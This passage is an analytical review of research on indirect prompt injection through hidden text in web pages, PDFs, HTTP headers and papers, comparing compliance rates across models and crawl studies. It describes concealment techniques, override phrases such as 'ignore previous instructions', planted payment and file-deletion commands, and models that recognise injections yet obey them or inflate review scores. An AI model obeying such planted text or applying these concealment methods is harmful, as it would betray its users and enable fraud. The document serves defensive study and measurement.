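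Hints still had some effect without the tool, but less. Sonnet's 16.9% compliance rate with the tool off implies that it followed the hidden text in about 22% of the hinted runs, evidently without running any code. For the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, compliance reached 98% to 100% with both the tool and a hint.

Someone who plants text in a web page can't normally write the system message, so Graves distinguishes a passive attacker, who controls only the content, from an active one, who can also influence the rest of the prompt, perhaps through a tool description. The unhinted runs represent the passive attacker. He suggests reading the hinted results as a measure of whether models can decode invisible text when prompted. That seems right, especially since telling a model that there is a hidden instruction comes close to asking it to look for one. An attacker could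 put decoding rules in the visible part of a page, but a person might notice them, and Graves didn't test whether a model would follow rules placed there.

The test also put the hidden text in the user's own question rather than in a tool output. Models learn to give users more authority than tool outputs, so the same characters in a fetched page might have less effect. The test covers one step of an indirect injection, reading the invisible text, and the text's placement probably favours the attacker.

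Attacks could still succeed despite the low unhinted rates. A rate of 1.1% is one reply in 90, the usual number of runs per condition, and with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 6%. Rehberger's demonstrations also show Claude models obeying tag characters without decoding rules, in coding tools and in a skill. These results can both be right. Graves set each hidden instruction against a plain question with a known answer, and he did not count replies that gave both answers. Rehberger's instructions had less competition, since one was in a file that looked empty and another was in a skill, which an agent is supposed to follow. He could also adjust a demonstration until it worked.

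The hints also complicate Graves's comparison of plain hidden requests with those that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. The hostile wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, which he takes as a sign that training taught them to resist such language. For Sonnet, it seemed to raise compliance from 43.7% to 59.6%. But every run with the hostile wording included full decoding rules, while about a third of the runs with plain requests included no hint. Without the unhinted runs, Sonnet's compliance with plain requests is roughly 62% to 66%, and the apparent increase disappears. Haiku's smaller increase, which was not statistically significant, also disappears.

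Automatic grading adds some error too. On questions with no hidden text, Haiku's measured accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool. Graves attributes this to long replies that his word-matching program misread, and says the program may have missed some cases of compliance for the same reason.

### Differences between providers

With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of plain requests in zero-width binary and almost none in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed 48% to 68% in zero-width binary and all of them in tag characters. Graves concludes that each company's models follow requests more often in one encoding than in the other. He suggests that their tokenizers may be responsible, since one might keep tag characters as distinct tokens while another merges them, but he did not inspect the tokenizers.

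A filter would be a simpler explanation for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI removes tag characters before the text reaches the model, as Rehberger's reports suggest, then decoding rules and Python are useless because nothing is left to decode. Graves proposes checking the tokenizers' vocabularies to test his hypothesis, but this wouldn't reveal a filter that acts before tokenization. The difference matters in practice because a company can add or remove a filter without changing the model, and a developer who runs the model outside the company's own service may not get the filter.

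The evidence that models from the same company are more susceptible to the same encoding is weak. Haiku complied slightly more often with zero-width binary than with tags, unlike the other two Claude models. GPT-4o-mini complied so rarely with either that the difference hardly matters. An attacker wouldn't need to know the provider, because the same text can carry both encodings.

GPT-4o-mini's low rates probably reflect limited ability more than caution. Rehberger reported something similar about SWE-1, a model from the coding company Windsurf. The model seemed to detect tag characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions. A stronger successor to such a model could be easier to attack.

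### Newer models

The newest models in Graves's test were GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. There is some evidence of changes since then, but it comes from products rather than controlled tests. In early February 2026, Claude Code followed instructions that Rehberger had hidden in a skill using tag characters. When he tried again on 10 February, it consistently detected the invisible text and refused. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger leaves open whether Anthropic had made a deliberate change. He adds that the company's web app, claude.ai, had no such protection for skills when he checked it at about the same time.

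Studies published later in the year mostly rely on these earlier demonstrations. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) says several leading models follow instructions in tag characters, but cites Rehberger's 2024 work. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) analyses Rehberger's skill attack as a case study.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five more recent models, and four of them never carried out any of 43 hidden instructions collected from GitHub. But those instructions were in HTML comments, in ordinary letters that the models didn't need to decode. Rehberger expects stronger models to decode invisible text more reliably, with or without tools. They may also refuse to act on it more often, so Graves's compliance rates could be too low or too high for current models.

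## Controlled tests with hidden text in web pages and documents

Instructions in HTML comments, metadata or white text use ordinary letters, so a model can read them without the decoding rules and Python that mattered in Reverse CAPTCHA. Researchers have found that models follow these instructions between 0.2% and 84.7% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences in test design.

### Real injections and a summarising task

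Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues tested models with injections from real web pages. They found thousands by searching existing collections of web data, removed duplicates, chose one page for each distinct instruction and drew 100 of these pages at random. Thirteen models then summarised each of the 100 pages in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every reply to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page, and whether it had pointed out the injection.

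| Representation | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of those. On plain text, the small models followed it in 8.0% of runs, while the averages for medium, large and closed models were between 2.4% and 3.4%. With the other three representations, the ten bigger models, which included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, followed an injection a handful of times in 3,000 runs.

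The rate for plain text is probably lower than the rate at which the model follows instructions it receives. Plain text normally leaves out headers, comments and metadata, so some of those runs presumably contained no instruction to follow. Khodayari and colleagues don't give a separate rate for runs where the instruction reached the model.

### Failed runs and recognised injections

The errors complicate the comparison between representations. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some pages exceeded the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once. A model that fails to produce a summary can't follow an injection, so these runs lowered the compliance rate without being evidence that the model resisted.

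Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only slightly, to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. The errors alone therefore don't explain the gap with plain text, and the researchers' explanation, that markup gives the model clues that an instruction is hidden, remains possible. But leaving out those runs also removes the longest pages, so the formats are no longer compared on the same pages. In practice, a developer whose agent kept failing on long pages would probably shorten them or convert them to plain text, and the model might then follow the injection.

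A model can also recognise an injection and still obey it, as happened in six runs. In some, the model switched to German as instructed, and in others it returned the requested output along with a warning about the page.

Six is few compared with the 838 runs in which a model pointed out the injection, so a warning in the reply was usually a good sign. But the two closed models gave a warning in only 25.1% of runs and the small models in only 4.8%, so a user can't assume that a page is clean just because the model didn't mention an injection.

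The experiment used one task and no tools. Khodayari and colleagues say results could be higher or lower for a complete agent, which has its own system message, tools and safeguards.

### Eight techniques on made-up pages

Verma and Yadav had found much higher rates a year earlier, also by testing summaries. They made 141 web pages, such as blogs, product listings and privacy policies, and a copy of each with a hidden instruction. Each injected copy used one of eight techniques, chosen at random. The model received the page's full HTML and visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary. A person then judged whether the instruction had affected the summary.

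Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29.3%) and Gemma 9B on 22 of 140 (15.7%).

| Technique | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |

These successes add up to the totals for both models, so the other four techniques (display:none, a screen-reader label, alt text and a Base64-encoded attribute) apparently never worked. If the random choice spread the techniques evenly, each appeared on about 18 pages, and Llama followed nearly every instruction in a meta tag.

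Some of these differences have plausible explanations. The meta tag used holds the page's description, so a model writing a summary might well rely on it. Transparent text may have reached the model twice, because browser functions that return a page's visible text usually leave out display:none elements but keep transparent ones. But each technique was tested on so few pages that the ranking could easily change in another test.

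Verma and Yadav also measured how similar the summaries of the clean and injected copies were. Average word overlap was about the same for the two models, at 0.30 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Llama had followed nearly twice as many instructions. Two summaries of the same page can differ even without an attack, so the score is weak evidence of whether an attack worked, and the human judgments are better.

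The type of instruction probably explains much of the difference from the results of Khodayari and colleagues. Verma and Yadav's published example tells the model to write its summary like a pirate, which it can do while still doing what the user asked. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web tell the model to abandon its task and output random numbers or other nonsense, which a model has more reason to ignore.

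### Hidden text aimed at phishing detectors

Phishing pages imitate a trusted company's website to steal passwords. Some security systems ask a language model whether a page is phishing, and the criminal who made the page can include text addressed to the model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested how well this works.

The researchers built imitation login pages for ten brands, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They wrote 25 messages to the model and tried each one in eight places, such as the title, a comment, a transparent image or text in nearly the same colour as the background. Each combination of brand, message and place had its own page, for a total of 2,000. The model received each page's HTML, a screenshot and a web address made of random letters. Without a message, all four models identified all ten pages as phishing in each of five trials.

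The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The short prompt asked whether the site was phishing, while the detailed prompt explained how to check the address, appearance and HTML. InjectDefuser is the researchers' own defence. The last column covers 225 pages that they made by adding messages to 25 real phishing sites.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | Real sites, short prompt |
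|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% |

Koide and colleagues counted any result other than a valid "phishing" answer as a success for the attacker, so these rates don't measure how often the model declared a phishing page safe. Some messages tried to make the model refuse to answer, produce output in the wrong format or write until it ran out of space. Counting these failures is reasonable for an automated detector, which may let a page through if it gets no usable answer. But it makes the rates hard to compare with those from the summarising tests, where a failed run counted as a failed attack.

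The most effective messages falsely presented the page as trustworthy, for example by describing it as a university's security training site. They succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast with the short prompt. Such a message need not contain any instruction. The model may be following its user's request but relying on a false claim about the page, so training a model to ignore commands in web content might not help.

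Messages in metadata, comments, scripts and invisible elements generally worked better than faint text or images. Faint text still had some effect on models that received only a screenshot. In a small test of 40 pages, text close to the background colour made GPT-5 give a wrong or unusable answer 20.0% of the time when asked whether a page requested login details, and 12.5% when asked which brand it showed.

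InjectDefuser marks page content as untrusted, looks up the brand's real web addresses and checks the format of the model's answer. It reduced the attack success rate for every model, but Llama still failed on most of the pages. It also raised the share of 250 legitimate websites that Gemma wrongly flagged, from 6.5% with the short prompt to 25.2%. GPT-5's false alarm rate stayed below 2%.

### Detecting hidden text in PDFs

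The largest controlled collection of documents, Thienpreecha and Subramanian's CrackedPDFs, is designed to test whether software can spot a hidden instruction before a model reads it, not whether the model obeys it. It contains 9,774 PDFs with injected instructions and 19,548 harmless ones. Some of the harmless PDFs are matched copies of the same documents with harmless changes, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing that someone edited the file.

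The researchers tested detectors on 2,919 PDFs, of which 973 contained an injection. They kept all versions of a document together when splitting the data, so that no detector had trained on a near-copy of a test file. One detector, a small model from Meta called PromptGuard that looks for suspicious wording, received only the extracted text and found 25.2% of the injections.

Their own detector combined the extracted text with information about how the PDF draws it, such as its position, colour and font size. It found 971 of the 973 injections and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. Its F1 score, which combines the share of injections found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.960 out of 1. PromptGuard scored 0.390. Two detectors that used only the drawing information scored 0.502 and 0.651, so that information wasn't enough by itself.

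A simple detector based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but only because it had learned to recognise a fixed marker that the researchers had wrapped around each hidden instruction. They removed such markers from the text given to their combined detector. When they trained that detector on randomly shuffled labels, its F1 score fell to 0.500, as expected if its original result depended on real differences between the files.

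However, every injection in the collection came from one generator, and the documents were synthetic and one page long. When the researchers withheld whole types of attack from training, the detector did badly on some of them. For instructions spelled out by the first letters of successive lines or words, it gave the injected file the higher score in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The results are good evidence that a PDF's structure contains useful clues, but they tell us little about how the detector would perform on real documents with unfamiliar attacks.

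### Review scores for scientific papers

Peer review is the most studied case of hidden instructions in documents, partly because some authors have put such instructions in real papers. If a reviewer gives such a paper to a language model, the model may write a more favourable review than the paper deserves.

Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. The models reviewed each paper twice, once in its original form and once with an instruction at the top to write only a positive review. An altered font made the instruction look like a copyright notice. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many reached at least 8 with the instruction.

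| Model | Version date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |

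The paper's text gives an overall rate of 70.89% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the table shows a lower rate for each of the three conferences, so the text or the table must be wrong. The overall rate for GPT-5.4, 1.78%, agrees with the table.

Newer OpenAI models were much harder to influence than GPT-4o-mini, but the three Gemini models showed no such improvement over nearly a year. The effect also varied with the papers. GPT-4o-mini raised its scores to at least 8 for 91.9% of the ICLR 2023 papers it had scored low, but for only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025, although the rating scale and the instruction were the same. Li and colleagues don't explain this difference.

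In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction made the largest difference, and the most effective wording almost completely determined the outcome. Moving the original instruction to the end of the paper raised 87.3% of low-scored papers to at least 8, well above the rate for any other position. Repeating it up to nine times had no consistent effect.

The researchers also counted how often the review of the injected version contained fewer negative remarks than the review of the original. This happened for about a third of papers even with GPT-5.4, which hardly ever raised a score to 8. But two reviews of the same unchanged paper could also differ in the number of negative remarks, and the researchers did not compare such reviews. The promotion rates are more convincing because random variation is less likely to produce rates near 70%.

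Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could bring the acceptance rate to 100%. However, many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without the hidden instructions. For those models, the attack could add less than five percentage points, so a high acceptance rate after the attack is weak evidence that it had an effect. According to a later paper on AI reviewing, *ChatGPT* (2025), Keuper's experiment used 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024, converted from PDF to a simple text format before the models read them.

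*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports the same problem in a smaller test, which tried a hidden prompt of the kind found in real papers five times on GPT-4o. The model's ratings were already very high without the prompt, so the test could not show that the prompt had any effect. The prompt also included an instruction not to mention negative points, but the model mentioned them anyway.

Li and colleagues avoided this ceiling by looking only at papers with low original scores, but this left very few papers for some models. At every conference, Llama 3.3 70B gave fewer than 7% of papers a score below 8. Its promotion rate for ICLR 2023 is therefore based on about ten papers.

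The reviewer's own request can also outweigh the hidden one. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites an increase in average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but its author found no effect in his own test when he explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. The test was informal, but it fits the general pattern that an injection works better when it doesn't contradict the user. A reviewer who asks only for "a review" leaves its tone open.

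### An invisible sixth problem

A hidden instruction can fit the user's request so well that it hardly looks like an attack. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical. Both showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the second also had a sixth problem, a quadratic equation, in invisible text.

Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five problems and the challenge on the ordinary quiz, and on the altered quiz they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

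The two assistants didn't follow everything in the invisible text. Neither visibly complied with its requests for the model's identity and a cryptographic signature, or with an instruction based on a line from *The Shining*. Both noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as document content rather than instructions, and then solved the problem.

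How serious this is depends on what the user wanted. Here the user asked for a complete answer sheet, and the extra answer did no harm. Both assistants mentioned that the problem was hidden, and a teacher could easily delete the answer. Howard's concern is that whoever wrote the document, not the user, decided how much work the assistant did. In a more harmful document, the added item might be another payment to process or another file to attach.

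Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes a larger experiment with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in PDFs. The researchers compared files with no injected prompt, a prompt in black text and a prompt in white text, and found that hidden prompts significantly changed the answers of even advanced models. The black-text version makes it possible to test whether concealment itself affects the model.

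### Why the rates differ

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for browser agents, helps to separate some of the causes. Most of its material comes from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read over the previous year. The researchers identified the injections in these pages and rewrote the surrounding content to protect people's privacy. The benchmark contains 38,675 injected pages, each with a clean copy.

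In one test, seven models acted as agents on 1,024 tasks. With the original injections, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then rewrote each failed injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five models.

The original rates are similar to those Khodayari and colleagues found, which suggests that injections copied from the web seldom work on current models. The increase after rewriting shows that they fail largely because the injections themselves are weak. However, the attacker could see how the agent responded and try again from the same starting point, and it needed only one success in 64 attempts. Someone publishing a web page may lack these advantages, but with access to the same product they could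 test the page privately in much the same way before publishing it.

The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. After rewriting, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.6% of the time, while those that had to change something in an application succeeded 7.9% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%. Most of the hidden-text tests asked for a summary, a judgment or a score, so their results may overstate the risk of harmful actions, at least for these two models. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as Kimi K2 (97.0% and 91.4%).

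The definition of success can also change the measured rate several-fold. Chen and colleagues ran a separate test of 15 models in which another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each one had followed the injection, counting any movement towards the injected instruction, even if partial or unsuccessful. By this standard, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on 19.7% of pages while also recognising it when asked separately. In the stricter test, which required the attacker's goal to be met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of tasks. The tests also used different pages and set-ups, but the definition probably accounts for much of the gap.

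*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows the same effect within a single set of runs, though its attacks used visible pop-ups rather than hidden text. Without an effective defence, the agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed it in only 35.1%. Nearly all the completed attacks involved uploading a file. When the agent also had to delete or edit a file, it succeeded once in 108 runs. The agent failed to complete these attacks without resisting them, so a more capable agent might succeed.

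Newer models are not always safer by the looser measure. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra recognised but followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.8%. Across all 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it also flagged when asked to check the page. Khodayari and colleagues found only six such cases, but they counted only warnings that a model gave without being asked. Many models can apparently recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but during other tasks they either don't check or don't act on what they find.

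Neither browser-agent benchmark gives a compliance rate for hidden text alone. About 3,250 of the injected pages in *BrowseSafe++* have labels such as "hidden text", "HTML comment" or "alt text". But *BrowseSafe++* also used a model to check that each injection appeared in all four versions of its page, including the screenshot, and moved any that didn't. An HTML comment can't appear in a screenshot, so it is unclear how many of those injections were still hidden in the pages the agents read.

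## How much hidden instruction text crawls find on the web

Researchers have searched large archives of web pages to estimate how often an agent will come across hidden instructions. Khodayari and Acharya took the real injections for their summarising test from one of these searches. They processed 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. A host is a named server, such as www.example.org, and may have one page or millions.

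### Counting injections in Common Crawl

Running a language model on every page would have taken too much computation, so the researchers searched for specific phrases. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier studies and published attacks, then swapped in synonyms to build a list of 3,963. The Aho–Corasick string-matching algorithm let them search each page for every phrase in a single pass.

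The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, many of them in tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings, opened representative pages in a browser and read the unresolved cases one by one. They counted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system and wasn't just quoting one. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers without review, because a standard header is unlikely to contain such a phrase by accident.

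The crawl contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. The other 57% of matches were false alarms. About one in 124,000 addresses and one in 87,000 hosts were affected.

At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 pages chosen at random would have less than a 1% chance of encountering one of these injections. But agents don't choose pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common on those ranked below 100,000. Even among fairly popular sites, job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates. An attacker with a particular target would also choose a page that the target was likely to read, so the average for the whole web is a poor measure of that risk.

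### A few sites with many pages

The 285 hosts had an average of 34 affected pages each. One reason is that site operators had added 80.6% of the injections, and an operator can add the same text to every page by changing one server setting. A platform's customers had written another 17.6%, in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users, the classic way for a stranger to plant text on someone else's site, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts.

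Khodayari and Acharya also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet by IP address and can find servers that no web page links to. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra results can't be included in the base rate because the researchers searched only for servers that matched their phrases, so they don't know how many servers didn't match. Most of the study's figures on where injections were hidden and what they were for describe this combined collection, which is not a random sample of the web.

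Many of the injections repeat the same messages. After replacing details such as numbers with placeholders, the researchers sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the collection. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

Five of the ten templates that appeared on the most pages came from only one or two hosts each. Together, those five account for 4,274 injections, or 28% of the collection, from at most six hosts.

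By contrast, a template that tells the model to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, or about once per host. A header named X-LLM appeared 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. The numbers are so close that these are very probably the same injections, in which case one message in one header accounts for about half of the 2,042 hosts in the collection. Khodayari and Acharya saw no sign of coordination between sites, but a single operator with many servers, or a widely copied configuration file, could produce this result. The number of hosts is therefore probably larger than the number of people who decided to write to AI systems.

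### Where the instructions were

About half of the injections in the combined collection were in HTTP headers.

| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data, such as JSON-LD | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in HTML, JavaScript or XML | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

Browsers don't display headers, structured data, comments or metadata as part of the page, so the 70% of injections found there were hidden. To check the injections in ordinary HTML elements, the researchers loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish and examined the element that contained each instruction. They found 2,703 concealed and 236 visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and 86 were on pages that no longer loaded.

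Including the concealed instructions, between 87% and 88% of the collection was hidden. Another 1.5% was definitely visible, and the visibility of the remaining 11% is unknown.

Low contrast with the background was the most common form of concealment, with 2,397 cases. Another element covered the text in 1,860 cases, the text lay outside the visible part of the window in 1,802, and the letters were at most a pixel high in 1,358. Only 20 cases used the well-known trick of moving text far off the screen with a large negative offset. These counts overlap because the 2,703 concealed injections used the study's ten techniques 8,726 times in total, or about three techniques each.

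Some of this text may have been poorly hidden, since many people can read text just below the study's contrast threshold. If the researchers checked the window without scrolling, text lower down the page would have counted as outside it. A cookie banner could also have covered some text temporarily. These doubts affect at most the 2,703 injections in HTML elements, not the 70% in headers, comments and similar places.

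### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and Acharya assigned many injections to more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than the total. The largest category was disruption, with 8,894 injections, which mostly asked for random numbers, repeated words or other nonsense. There were 4,093 that tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work from AI systems, and 3,096 that tried to detect bots. To detect bots, some employers hide text in job adverts asking AI systems to include a giveaway phrase in the application. Other injections ask the agent to visit a particular address, which reveals that an agent has read the page.

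Attempts to improve someone's reputation were less common, at 1,521, and about a third of those came from one website that called itself the authoritative source on its subject. Only 48 injections promoted a job candidate, and only 13, on 10 hosts, tried to steal data. Nine of those 13 were requests for the model's system prompt (the developer's instructions to it), and four were requests for secrets such as access keys.

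The study classifies disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but a site owner who wants to keep scrapers away may write either kind of message. One published example contains a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Scrapers and crawlers were the main targets overall, and much of the "offensive" text looks like part of the same dispute over who may use a site's content.

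The search method also affected the results. Of the injections found, 99% included an instruction to drop the current task, but most of the search phrases were versions of that instruction. The figure is therefore only weak evidence that people who write injections seldom use subtler methods.

### How long injections stay online

The researchers searched the Internet Archive for older copies of each affected page in Common Crawl. They found copies from about a year earlier for 8,620 pages, and 5,672 of these (65.8%) already had an injection. The share was 77.3% six months before the crawl and 93.1% three months before.

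A single snapshot is more likely to catch an injection that stays up for years than one that stays up for a week, so these percentages overstate how long a typical injection lasts. The check in January 2026 instead followed injections forward in time and found that about a third of those in ordinary HTML elements had gone, for example because employers had closed job adverts or site owners had changed forms. Injections in headers probably last longer, since a server can keep sending the same header however often the page changes, but the study doesn't report their persistence separately.

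### Google's scan and Forcepoint's examples

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of several Common Crawl snapshots. Google also started by searching for phrases, then used its Gemini model to check whether each match seemed out of place in its document, and finished with human review. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

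Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests for AI systems to add useful context to a summary, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One site had text meant to send AI readers to a page that would never finish loading. Attempts to steal data were few and crude. Some websites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals experimenting or joking. It saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

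The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also doesn't save exactly the same pages every month, and a handful of hosts can supply more than a quarter of a collection, so one large site entering or leaving the archive could produce a change of this size. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, partly because agents can now do more and AI has made attacks cheaper to run. That is plausible, but a rise over three months is weak evidence for it.

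Khodayari and Acharya agree with Google that most injections are of low quality, but the two findings are not fully independent. Both searched Common Crawl for similar phrases, so both would have missed similar injections.

The security company Forcepoint published a more worrying set of examples in the same month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page gave full details of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Another used a meta tag to direct agents to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe. A third message appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test, perhaps to find vulnerable AI systems before trying something more harmful.

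Forcepoint described ten injections, which shows that attempted payment fraud exists but not how common it is. A domain that OffSeq's threat listing gives for the Forcepoint report is also in Unit 42's list, where the hidden text is an instruction for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Treating the two reports as separate evidence would therefore count that site twice. Khodayari and Acharya had no category for payments, so their low figure for data theft doesn't contradict Forcepoint or Unit 42.

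### Headers in a later crawl

Half of the injections in the combined collection were in HTTP headers, and a later scan covered only headers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports the scan, in which the security company Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Most of these headers gave the address of another resource, such as the site's llms.txt, a text file that gives language models a short guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

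The thirty sites in the Signals Corps scan are consistent with the roughly 1,640 hosts on which Khodayari and Acharya found injections in headers, because most of those hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan. Only 179 hosts in Common Crawl had injections of any kind that the operator had added, including those in headers. That is at most 0.15 hosts with header injections per million pages, compared with 0.14 sites per million in the Signals Corps scan. The closeness is partly luck, since a site can include several hosts and the number of hosts doesn't rise in proportion to the number of pages. Neither scan suggests that an ordinary page is likely to have such a header.

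Andrews also shows how easily a careless search could inflate the numbers. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched AI-related keywords but weren't addressed to AI systems. A detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. Of the sites whose headers were meant for AI, fewer than one in 250 sent an injection.

Some of the rest could still affect an agent. An agent can follow each address in a header, and Andrews advises developers to treat the content at those addresses as untrusted too. In the company's own tests, Claude models ignored instructions in headers by default but usually obeyed them when the user had said to follow the site's directions.

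### Other kinds of file

Injections seem to be rare in llms.txt files, even though people write these files for language models and few visitors open them. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* describes a search of 584,107 such files, mostly from a large random sample of hosts. Search Engine Journal reports that ten files matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at the model. Four were real injections, which the owners had added to make a point, and the other six were false alarms. The four injections amount to about 7 per million files, close to the rate for web pages. A further 3,793 files contained milder guidance, such as which pages to concentrate on.

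A May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, which Search Engine Journal also mentions, found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, more than a thousand times the rate of 8 per million for web pages. An applicant may well expect a model to read the file and can benefit directly if it follows the hidden instructions, whereas the owner of an ordinary web page usually has no such motive. The web page rate is therefore almost irrelevant to a company that screens applicants with a language model.

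### Why Unit 42 found more visible text

Unit 42 studied injections in data that Palo Alto Networks gathers through its security work. The most common method was visible plain text (37.8%), followed by HTML attributes (19.8%) and CSS settings that stop an element from displaying (16.9%). Khodayari and Acharya, however, could confirm that an injection was visible in only 1.5% of cases.

Unit 42's list of delivery methods doesn't include headers, which explains a small part of the difference. Excluding headers from the other collection raises the confirmed visible share from 1.5% to 3.1%. Even if every injection that had vanished or become unreachable had once been visible, the share would be only 25.4%.

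The definition of "visible" probably matters more. For example, Unit 42 classes a message in the footer of a fake betting company site as visible, though it notes that visitors tend to overlook footers. The stricter test could have counted the same message as hidden if its contrast was low or visitors had to scroll down to see it.

The two studies also looked for different things. The footer recommends the site as the only trustworthy one, which can influence a model without telling it to ignore anything. A search based mainly on override phrases would miss many such messages, and there is less reason to hide them. Unit 42 concentrates on malicious websites, including a scam page written to get past an AI system that reviews adverts, while Common Crawl collects pages of every sort. Unit 42's report gives no sample size, so readers can't tell whether a few large sites dominate its percentages,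 as they do in the Common Crawl data.

Definitions also affect how dangerous the injections seem. Unit 42 put 14.2% of its cases under data destruction and rated that category critical, because its ratings reflect the harm that would result if a model obeyed. Hidden text telling any AI reader to delete its database therefore gets the highest rating, even if hardly any model that reads it has access to a database. Khodayari and Acharya counted 157 injections with destructive or similar commands, about 1% of their collection. Both studies include a message that asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates it as low severity, while Khodayari and Acharya classify it as an offensive attempt to disrupt a system.

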